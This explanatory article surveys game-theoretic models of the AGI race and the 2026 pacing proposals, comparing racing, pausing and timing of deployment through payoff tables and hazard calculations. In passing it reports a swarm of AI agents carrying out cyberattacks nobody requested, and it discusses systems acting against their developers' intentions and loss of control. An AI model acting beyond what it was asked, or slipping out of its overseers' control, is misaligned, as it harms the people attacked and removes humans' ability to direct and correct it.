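# Game-theoretic models of the AGI race and why they reach different policy conclusions

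## What an AGI race model is and what the models disagree about

An AGI race model is a mathematical description of companies or states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use such models to find out when a competitor does better by going fast or by holding back, and their answers conflict. Tan (2025, revised May 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the prospect of a disaster that would strike all competitors alike does not slow the race, however large the disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, rather than AGI. They find that if states consider losing control over AI bad enough, accepting a moratorium is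 in each state's own interest.

Both papers assume that competitors are rational and self-interested, that winning can bring a large advantage, and that a loss of control ruins winner and loser alike. They disagree about how much one competitor's restraint can change, and in each paper the answer is an assumption, not a result of the model.

AGI race models draw on economists' work since the late 1970s on races to develop new technologies, and on the games that students of nuclear strategy have long used to describe arms races and deterrence. In the economists' models, a firm that fails loses at most what it invested. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that their AI model differs from these because research itself exposes all the firms to a common disaster. According to Roussel and colleagues, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman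 was the first to formalize how competition leads AI developers to skimp on safety.

### What a formal model does

A modeller picks a few features of a situation, gives each a symbol, and derives what the competitors would do. The result is always conditional on who the competitors are, what they want and what they know. A reader can change a single assumption and see whether the recommendation still holds. The drawback is that the modeller has to leave things out. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, treat each state as one rational actor. They point out that a governing party in the United States also competes for office on a four-year cycle, which may favour short-term decisions at odds with the country's long-term interest.

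AGI race models use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Roussel and colleagues introduce it with two friends who choose between two coffee shops. Suppose the friends, called players in game theory, are Ana and Ben. Each has two strategies, going to Ana's favourite shop or going to Ben's. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Ana's payoff is 3 if she sits with Ben at her favourite, 2 if she sits with him at his, 1 if she sits alone at hers and 0 if she sits alone at his. Ben's payoffs mirror hers.

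Suppose both go to Ana's favourite, which gives her 3 and Ben 2. Ben would drop to 1 if he left for his own favourite, and Ana would drop to 0 if she left, so neither moves. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Meeting at Ben's favourite is also an equilibrium. Going to separate favourites is not, because each gets 1 and either would gain by joining the other. The friends cannot tell from the theory which equilibrium they will reach, and an equilibrium need not be good for anybody.

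The race models differ in their players and in the strategies available to them. Fudenberg and Koh's players are two firms that maximise profit. Roussel and colleagues model two states that care about survival, prosperity and their position in the world. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) use states that put their own security first, and they note that the case for racing also requires those states to be well informed about the military advantage that superintelligence might bring. Each state in Roussel and colleagues' model chooses once between racing and pausing, Tan's developers choose when to deploy, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms set their speed at every instant, anywhere from a full stop to the maximum. Being able to change speed matters because it lets a firm respond to a rival that breaks a truce, which a state that chooses only once cannot do.

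### Three games in ordinary numbers

Most arguments about AI races are based on one of three small games. In each, two developers in the same position can either race (develop as fast as possible, sacrificing some safety) or hold back. The table shows one developer's payoffs; the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| What the developers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
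| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Equilibria | Both race | Both hold back, or both race | Both race |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each developer therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 6. A promise to hold back does not help, since each gains by breaking it. A penalty that subtracts 3 from the payoff for racing makes holding back the better choice in both cases, because racing then yields 5 against a rival that holds back and −1 against one that races.

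Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 8 to 4 turns the game into a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A developer now does better by holding back if its rival holds back (6 rather than 4) and by racing if its rival races (2 rather than 0). Its choice therefore depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold back. If it puts that probability at p, holding back yields 6p on average and racing yields 4p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p exceeds one half. Some authors call this game a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a coordination game.

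Deadlock differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the payoff when both race, which rises from 2 to 7. Two developers might see these payoffs if they believe that developing AI fast will be safe and lucrative. Racing is again the only equilibrium, but both developers now prefer it to mutual restraint, so neither would want a treaty.

Race models often account for the risk of catastrophe by averaging payoffs over the possible outcomes. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, any race, whether one developer races or both do, carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves each with −12. Racing alone is now worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 12 = 4. If both race, each gets −0.8, and a developer that holds back while its rival races gets −2.4. Mutual restraint still gives each developer 6, so the risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

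If the disaster is ten times worse, racing against a rival that holds back becomes a very bad choice, worth −17.6. Against a rival that races, racing yields −22.4 and holding back yields −24, so racing is still better by the same 1.6 as before. Developers in Tan's model are in this second situation, because their rivals will deploy regardless. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses still has some chance of finishing first and doing so safely, so restraint can lower the danger even if its rival races.

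### Capability, regulation and rivalry

The models also differ in which part of the race they examine most closely. Some focus on capability: who leads, by how much, and how much speed a developer gives up for each gain in safety. One such question is whether a company one year ahead of its nearest rival will spend that year on safety work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety knowledge, so a follower adds no risk until it catches up with the leader.

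Others focus mainly on regulation and want to know when a rule changes what developers do, such as how large the penalty for a disaster must be before a developer prefers waiting to deploying first. A small penalty may change nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if racing carries a charge of 1, a developer still does better by racing, with 7 instead of 6 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore still race, and each ends up with 1 less than before.

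Models of rivalry deal with what a state loses if an enemy wins. A typical question is how much risk of catastrophe a state would accept to stop a hostile power from winning safely. Roussel and colleagues measure the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, with a safe victory worth 1. At an advantage of 0.7, the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, perhaps because new medicines and cheaper goods spread across borders, while at 1 it gets nothing. Tan assumes that the loser's share is close to zero, which is a major reason the race in Tan's model is so fierce.

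Many models combine these elements. Roussel and colleagues combine a capability gap with a winner's advantage to evaluate a moratorium. Tan starts with a race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, adds safety research that improves with time, and works out the effects of liability rules.

The models differ on six policy recommendations. One is to race for a lead, so that the safer or friendlier party gets to AGI first. Another is joint pacing, in which rivals agree to develop no faster than safety knowledge allows. A pause goes further and stops capability development for a time. Governments could also regulate development through liability, testing or speed limits. Some models imply that there should be fewer developers, because each additional competitor adds pressure; Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium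 is rational. Finally, developers could commit in advance to share the prize if they win, which would make second place less frightening.

### The pacing proposals of 2026 and their critics

These questions were fairly academic until the summer of 2026. On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as reported by Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that leading companies might be close to automating AI research and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not specify when anyone should use them. By the next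 day, more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) went further in September and called for a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Under the plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek terms with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reported that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all voiced support within nine hours. In November, *We Must Pace the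 Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself, and rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. By then Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators, a step that the White House also urged on the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations described Anthropic and OpenAI's view as a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Taken literally, this description fits a stag hunt at least as well. If each company would hold back once it knew the other was doing so, inspectors who could confirm this would solve most of the problem. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company that learned its rival was holding back would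 speed up, so penalties would have to back up inspections.

Some critics suspect that the slowdown would serve the companies that propose it. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported the worry that a slowdown would entrench the leading laboratories just as many others try to catch up. The columnist Cory Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argued that the US giants would love to stop battling each other and to be protected from China, and that fear of AI might get them both. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A model with two identical firms cannot represent this concern, because it leaves out the firm that the rules would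 shut out.

The other objection concerns China. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, and others argued that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees, saying that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show the call for a slowdown to be a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they bind. A refusal would be weaker evidence than he claims, because even sincere companies might be unable to slow down on their own. In a stag hunt, two such companies could slow down together once they trusted each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would need someone to enforce the agreement. Amodei also says that some forms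 of coordination are legally difficult without the government's help.

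## How fast to develop AGI if there were no rival

Race models usually conclude that competitors develop AGI too fast. Modellers define the right speed as the one that a single developer with no rival would choose, called the single decision-maker benchmark. Suppose two laboratories race and finish in 18 months. If a single laboratory would also have taken 18 months, rivalry has done no harm, and a rule that slowed both would only postpone the benefits of AGI. If a single laboratory would have taken five years, rivalry has removed three and a half years of safety work.

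The best speed without a rival depends on who the decision-maker is. A company that counts only its own profits will choose a different speed from a government that counts every citizen's life. Two models can therefore give the same account of how rivals behave but lead to different conclusions about whether those rivals should slow down.

### State risk and step risk

A developer without rivals still has to weigh two kinds of risk. State risk comes from having a capable system in use, and it grows over time because the system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Step risk is also called transition risk, a term that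 Binder (2021) traces to Toby Ord in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

Economists measure both dangers with a hazard rate, the chance per month that catastrophe occurs if it has not already occurred. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month gives an H of 0.12 over a year, and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent.

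Suppose a developer is one step away from AGI. Its current system carries a hazard of 0.01 a month, the step carries a hazard of 0.5, and the danger ends once the step is complete. The developer can take the step now or wait a year.

| Choice | State hazard | Step hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the step now | 0 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0.12 | 0.50 | 46% |
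| Wait a year while research halves both hazards | 0.09 | 0.25 | 29% |

Delay lowers the total risk only if safety research reduces the hazards fast enough. Without any learning, a year's delay just adds a year of state risk. If research shrinks the hazards by 2 per cent a month, a month of waiting cuts the step hazard by 0.01 but adds 0.01 of state hazard, so the developer gains nothing. Halving the hazards in a year requires a reduction of almost 6 per cent a month, well above that threshold. If no dangerous step lay ahead, waiting would add risk however fast knowledge grew.

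At the faster rate, each month of waiting lowers the risk, so a developer that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would never develop AGI. A developer that also values having AGI sooner will eventually stop waiting. If it discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, or 0.25 per cent a month, it will wait as long as another month lowers H by at least 0.0025. In the example, it waits about 35 months and accepts a 19 per cent probability of catastrophe.

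### Gan's model with one developer

The economist Li Gan builds a fuller version of this calculation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers AI development between two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The period starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which is somewhat beyond AGI. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period.

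The developer divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, 45 per cent serves customers, 50 per cent goes to capability research and 5 per cent to safety. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Capability then grows according to

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period, since better AI speeds up AI research. At full speed the developer needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and 3 months for the second.

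Safety knowledge, S, accumulates month by month, and faster if more compute goes to safety. It reduces both kinds of danger:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

When 5 per cent of compute goes to safety research, a year of learning multiplies every later hazard by 0.36. At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent probability of ending in catastrophe, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months.

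Cutting research delays arrival less than one might expect. If T is the arrival date in months and x the research share in per cent, Gan's formula becomes

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

A research share of 50 per cent gives 18 months. A share of 25 per cent makes the right-hand side 3.59, which gives 22.1 months. With half the research compute, research still runs at 71 per cent of the speed, and after six months, growth in total compute has replaced what the developer gave up.

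Gan defines the value of a month as the cumulative hazard removed by one more month of delay. At full speed it is 8.3 per cent, so the first month of delay lowers H from 1.39 to about 1.30 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent. The value falls as the developer slows down, because the knowledge it has gathered leaves less hazard to remove. With a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, the developer should keep slowing until the value of a month falls to that rate. It would then put 0.06 per cent of its compute into capability research, take 69 months and face a 6 per cent probability of catastrophe. Gan derives these figures from the best common rule for a group of laboratories, but a single laboratory without rivals would solve the same problem. Three competing laboratories finish in 18 months.

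This benchmark counts only what the laboratories have at stake, leaving out customers, who lose services when development slows, and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. It also depends heavily on how much the developer learns from safety research. If the developer learned nothing, a month of delay would have negative value at every speed in Gan's calibration, and there would be no reason to slow down.

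Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, a target adapted from the same example, and assumed that state and step risk contribute equally at full speed. Gan also runs the model with a full-speed risk of 25 per cent. The length of the period is just as uncertain. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, but its 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The weakest input is probably the productivity of safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured it in units of hazard.

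### What speed is worth

The developer in Gan's model hurries only because it discounts the future. Other papers try to work out what speed is worth to society. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) examines whether faster technological progress makes civilisation more likely to survive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the longest and best lives.

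| | Lives saved by speed | Future people | Learning about safety | What cannot be undone | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | AI may halve mortality | Count, at a discount | None | Extinction | Caution, unless AI lengthens lives or wellbeing keeps rising with income |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | None; the gain is productivity | No separate role | Society learns about risks over time | Some of the damage | Gradual adoption |
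| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Not counted | Central, through long-term survival | Richer societies buy more safety | Catastrophe | Usually faster |
| Bostrom | Central | Left out | Safety improves, fastest once AGI exists | A failed launch | Fast to AGI, then often a short pause |

The most direct argument for speed is that people are already dying. Bostrom says 170,000 people die each day, and expects that superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die of heart disease, whereas opponents of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching with a probability x of killing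 everyone gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 as long as x is below 97 per cent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best moment to launch is when the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is today's yearly mortality (2.5 per cent, to match 40 years of remaining life), m₁ is mortality after a successful launch (0.07 per cent) and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the probability of catastrophe. Roughly speaking, people should wait as long as a year of safety work cuts that probability by more than their chance of dying of something else in the meantime. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these delays:

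| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays come when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it hardly improves, waiting loses lives for little gain in safety, and if it improves very fast, the safety work is soon done.

With Gan's inputs, which are an initial risk of 75 per cent that safety research multiplies by 0.36 each year, the same formula gives a delay of about 3.4 years and a risk at launch of 2 per cent. In Gan's own model, a single developer adds a little over four years to the full-speed schedule. The comparison is rough because the two models treat risk differently, but the similarity makes sense because Gan's discount rate of 3 per cent a year has much the same effect as Bostrom's mortality of 2.5 per cent. Someone who accepts the surgery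 analogy and finds Gan's scenario plausible should therefore want considerably more delay than a racing industry would allow.

Bostrom's mortality figure probably overstates the harm of delay. Deaths of 170,000 a day are about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the 2.5 per cent in the formula. Most people now alive will die in old age, decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a delay of a few years than a constant death rate implies. Bostrom notes, however, that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours a shorter delay.

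Jones begins with a basic model in which AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction a year. In this model, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of growth to risk. In the United States a year of life is now worth about six times consumption, or $250,000 against $40,000. How soon it reaches ten times depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing levels off towards a ceiling, as economists more often assume, a rise of 57 per cent can be enough, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio of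 growth to risk is five, and society should not start using AI because a year of life is already worth more than five times consumption.

In Jones's model, society should accept much more risk from AI if AI also lengthens lives. Suppose society must decide once whether to adopt AI, and wellbeing has an upper limit. It should then accept a risk of at most 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year, and at most 7.1 per cent even for unlimited consumption. If AI also halves mortality, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, the acceptable risk at 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent. This is because extra income matters less and less to people who are already rich, while extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way.

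### Whose future counts

The surgery analogy and the 97 per cent limit give no weight to people who might be born later. Bostrom acknowledges this, and an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk for future work. Binder had already found that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should.

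In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting healthy life-years leaves this out. Bostrom replied that the analysis covers one component of a wider moral view, and that people who care about their parents have a reason to hurry. Another commenter argued that the model omits the possibility that AI leaves many people in permanent servitude, which would be worse than death. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI. That fits the paper's now-or-never calculation better than its timing model, which can recommend waiting for years.

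Giving more weight to the future does not always favour caution. When Jones lowers the discount rate almost to zero, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves mortality unchanged. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer. This result depends on the choice being now or never. If society could have the same longer lives ten years later and at lower risk, future generations would lose very little by the delay. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing is optimal in some cases.

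### The danger of standing still

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for faster development as a way to protect the long-term future. They note that the world already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If each level of technology has its own hazard rate, or yearly risk of catastrophe, the danger at that level is the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. A stretch of progress with a hazard rate of 0.001 a year adds 0.02 to cumulative hazard if it lasts 20 years, but 0.01 if it lasts 10. A civilisation that stopped developing would keep its current hazard rate forever, and even a small constant rate makes catastrophe certain eventually. A long future therefore requires reaching a state in which the hazard rate keeps falling towards zero, and faster progress gets there sooner.

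They also give a reason to expect such a state. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls. In their model, this makes long-term survival possible only if the value of extra income falls quickly enough as people get richer, the same assumption that makes Jones cautious about gambling with AI.

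The argument is strong against stopping for good, but it applies less to slowing AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a speed-up of all technologies together, including protective ones. They show that if safety measures follow their own timetable, accelerating everything else can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Gan's model is close to this exception, because in it a month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge however capable the AI is. If researchers learn mainly by studying stronger systems, a month of delay at today's level is worth much less. The choice of speed therefore depends heavily on how far safety knowledge depends on time spent on research and how far on the capability of the systems studied.

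Step risk further weakens the case for speed. If each new technology is equally dangerous whether it arrives early or late, bringing it forward leaves the total risk unchanged, and introducing several at once may be more dangerous than introducing them one by one. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. This does not settle whether AI is now developing faster or slower than that rate.

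### Learning before an irreversible choice

Delay gives society time to learn how dangerous an AI system is, as well as time for research that could make it safer. Suppose a new system is worth 10 a year for two years if it is safe, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it will cause permanent damage of 150. Adopting it now yields 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3 on average. If society will know after a year whether the system is safe, it can wait and adopt only a safe one, which yields 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. If society could instead withdraw an unsafe system at a total cost of 5, adopting now would yield 17.5 on average and would be better than waiting.

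Acemoglu and Lensman apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy, with misuse rather than extinction as the danger. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because it also raises the damage misuse could do. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt inefficiently even when they are not racing each other. The result concerns how quickly businesses adopt AI, so it does not by itself imply that laboratories should slow their research.

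Bostrom's extended model also includes tests that reveal how risky a system is. A fixed launch date is then worse than a rule that developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. Bostrom expects testing and safety research to be most productive once AGI exists and researchers can examine it, so the best policy in the extended model is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Gan agrees that later safety research may be more productive, but warns that postponing it leaves the earlier stages unprotected.

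Growth in compute during a pause can make later development safer or more dangerous. In Gan's model, compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that pauses for a year can then advance at its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and can give much of the rest to safety research. Bostrom fears that the same growth in hardware, together with better algorithms, could cause a sudden and more dangerous leap once a pause ends. The outcome depends on whether the developer keeps to its original pace after the pause, when it has the compute to go faster.

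## Payoff tables: when racing pays and when pausing does

A developer with a rival has to weigh both the danger of its own system and what the rival will do. In the simplest models, which leave out time and learning, each of two players decides once whether to race or pause. Advocates of racing often reason the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because each side would have a strong incentive to break it and would fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash made a related argument online in 2026. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. But building AGI and using it are the same act, Ash argued, so a country that has kept a promise not to build it has no way to retaliate.

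If they are right, racing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, quotes both arguments and tests them with a small payoff table.

### The cutoff at W/(W + C)

In the post's model, a player gains W if it builds AGI first and keeps control of it, and loses L if its rival does. Whoever builds AGI loses control of it with probability q, in which case both players lose C. If neither builds it, both get 0. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the payoffs. The table gives one player's average payoffs, with three examples in which W is 10 and C is 90.

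| What the players do | Formula | q = 5%, L = 10 | q = 20%, L = 10 | q = 2%, L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival does not | (1 − q)W − qC | 5 | −10 | 8 |
| Its rival builds, it does not | −(1 − q)L − qC | −14 | −26 | −1.8 |
| Both build | (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qC | −4.5 | −18 | 3.1 |
| Game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |

Against a rival that pauses, building pays if (1 − q)W is greater than qC. Rearranging gives

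q < W / (W + C).

If C is nine times W, the cutoff is 10 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, each player builds, although both would be better off if neither did. At a 20 per cent risk, each prefers to pause as long as the other does. If C is 99 times W, the cutoff is 1 per cent.

If the rival builds, building is always better than pausing, by (1 − q)(W + L)/2. C does not affect this comparison because the rival's project already exposes both players to the catastrophe. The cutoff therefore separates games in which racing is dominant from stag hunts.

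Ash wrote that deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was well above 50 per cent. The formula gives 50 per cent only if C equals W, so the figure suits someone who thinks ruin is only as bad as victory is good. The post also disputes Ash's contrast with nuclear weapons. If the attacker loses 2 by striking first because the enemy can still retaliate, each side loses 4 in a simultaneous exchange, and a side that absorbs the first strike loses 5, then nuclear war is a stag hunt too. In the AI race, the builder's own chance of losing control takes the place of retaliation.

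L does not appear in the cutoff, and the post concludes that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but fear of losing still affects how much the players must trust each other. If a player thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is better when

p × [qC − (1 − q)W] > (1 − p) × (1 − q)(W + L)/2.

The left-hand side is what pausing saves if the rival pauses, and the right-hand side is what pausing gives up if the rival builds. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, p has to exceed 44 per cent. If L rises from 10 to 30, the threshold rises to 62 per cent. With L at 10 and a risk of 11 per cent, just above the cutoff, it is 90 per cent. Even when a treaty is possible in theory, it can require near certainty that the other side will pause. The post calls verification and assurance the hard part.

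The game is a deadlock if

q < (W − L) / (W − L + 2C),

which requires winning to be worth more than losing costs. With W and L both at 10, even the smallest risk makes the players prefer restraint. If the loser is no worse off than before, they prefer a race as long as the risk is below 5.3 per cent. If the loser gains half as much as the winner, the limit is 7.7 per cent, and only risks between 7.7 and 10 per cent produce a prisoner's dilemma. The players can also disagree. If W and L are both 10 but one player has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it prefers a race at risks below about 6 per cent, while its rival would rather have a treaty.

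The cutoff depends on how people value winning (W) and catastrophe (C), so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about racing. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and infers that, given such leaders' own views, an agreement with China should be feasible. For someone who says 10 per cent, this holds only if C is at least nine times W. A commenter pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will end ageing might value winning far more than that. Bostrom's now-or-never calculation uses the same formula with W at 1,360 extra years of life and C at 40, which gives a cutoff of 97 per cent.

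### If one country will build AGI anyway

In the LessWrong post's table, two players that pause together prevent AGI altogether. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, assume that one of two countries is certain to build it. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which combines the probability and the severity of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

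(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is a country's average gain, before subtracting c, from accelerating while its rival does not. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, that gain is 16. With c at 10, accelerating alone yields 66 and mutual restraint yields 60, so both countries accelerate and get 50 each. With c at 20, accelerating alone yields 56, less than the 60 from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The game can also become a stag hunt if cutting corners adds little speed. If x is 0.45, the gain falls to 4, so a c of 10 is enough.

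In the common notation, A − B equals W + L, the full difference between winning and losing. Fear of losing therefore helps determine which game the countries are in, because a country that holds back together with its rival still has an even chance of coming second. Ash's worry is central to the kind of game if AGI is coming regardless, but irrelevant if a pause means no AGI. Despite its title, the report treats the dilemma as one of two cases. It gives no values for A, B, c and x, so it cannot show which case describes the United States and China.

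Abraham and colleagues then let the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round, which represents beliefs about how soon it will arrive. At 10 per cent a round, the countries collect interim returns for nine rounds on average, and at 50 per cent, for one. The table continues the example with two sets of interim returns, assuming each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives.

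| Interim returns and cost | Choice against a rival that holds back | AGI likely to be far off (10% a round) | AGI likely to be near (50% a round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back earns 5 a round, accelerating 4; c = 10 | Hold back | **105** | 65 |
| | Accelerate | 102 | **70** |
| Holding back earns 3 a round, accelerating 5; c = 20 | Hold back | 87 | **63** |
| | Accelerate | **101** | 61 |

In the upper half, players who believe AGI is near abandon caution, because the final prize outweighs a few rounds of better returns from caution. Abraham and colleagues stress this case. In the lower half, the effect reverses, because a distant AGI leaves more time to profit from going fast, while a near one makes the danger weigh more in players' decisions. Shorter timelines therefore make cooperation harder only if caution is more profitable in the meantime.

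A country can also punish a rival for accelerating. Abraham and colleagues examine a threat to respond by accelerating permanently from the next round. In the lower example with AGI far off, suppose each country earns 2 a round once both accelerate. The first to accelerate then gets about 62 instead of 101, which is less than the 87 from restraint. The threat works only if the countries can detect acceleration.

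### A pause that still has a winner

The RAND model subtracts c from both countries' payoffs even if the careful one finishes first, so a country cannot make AGI safer by holding back alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins. Superintelligence is safe if a state that has paused to work on safety still builds it first, but there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins.

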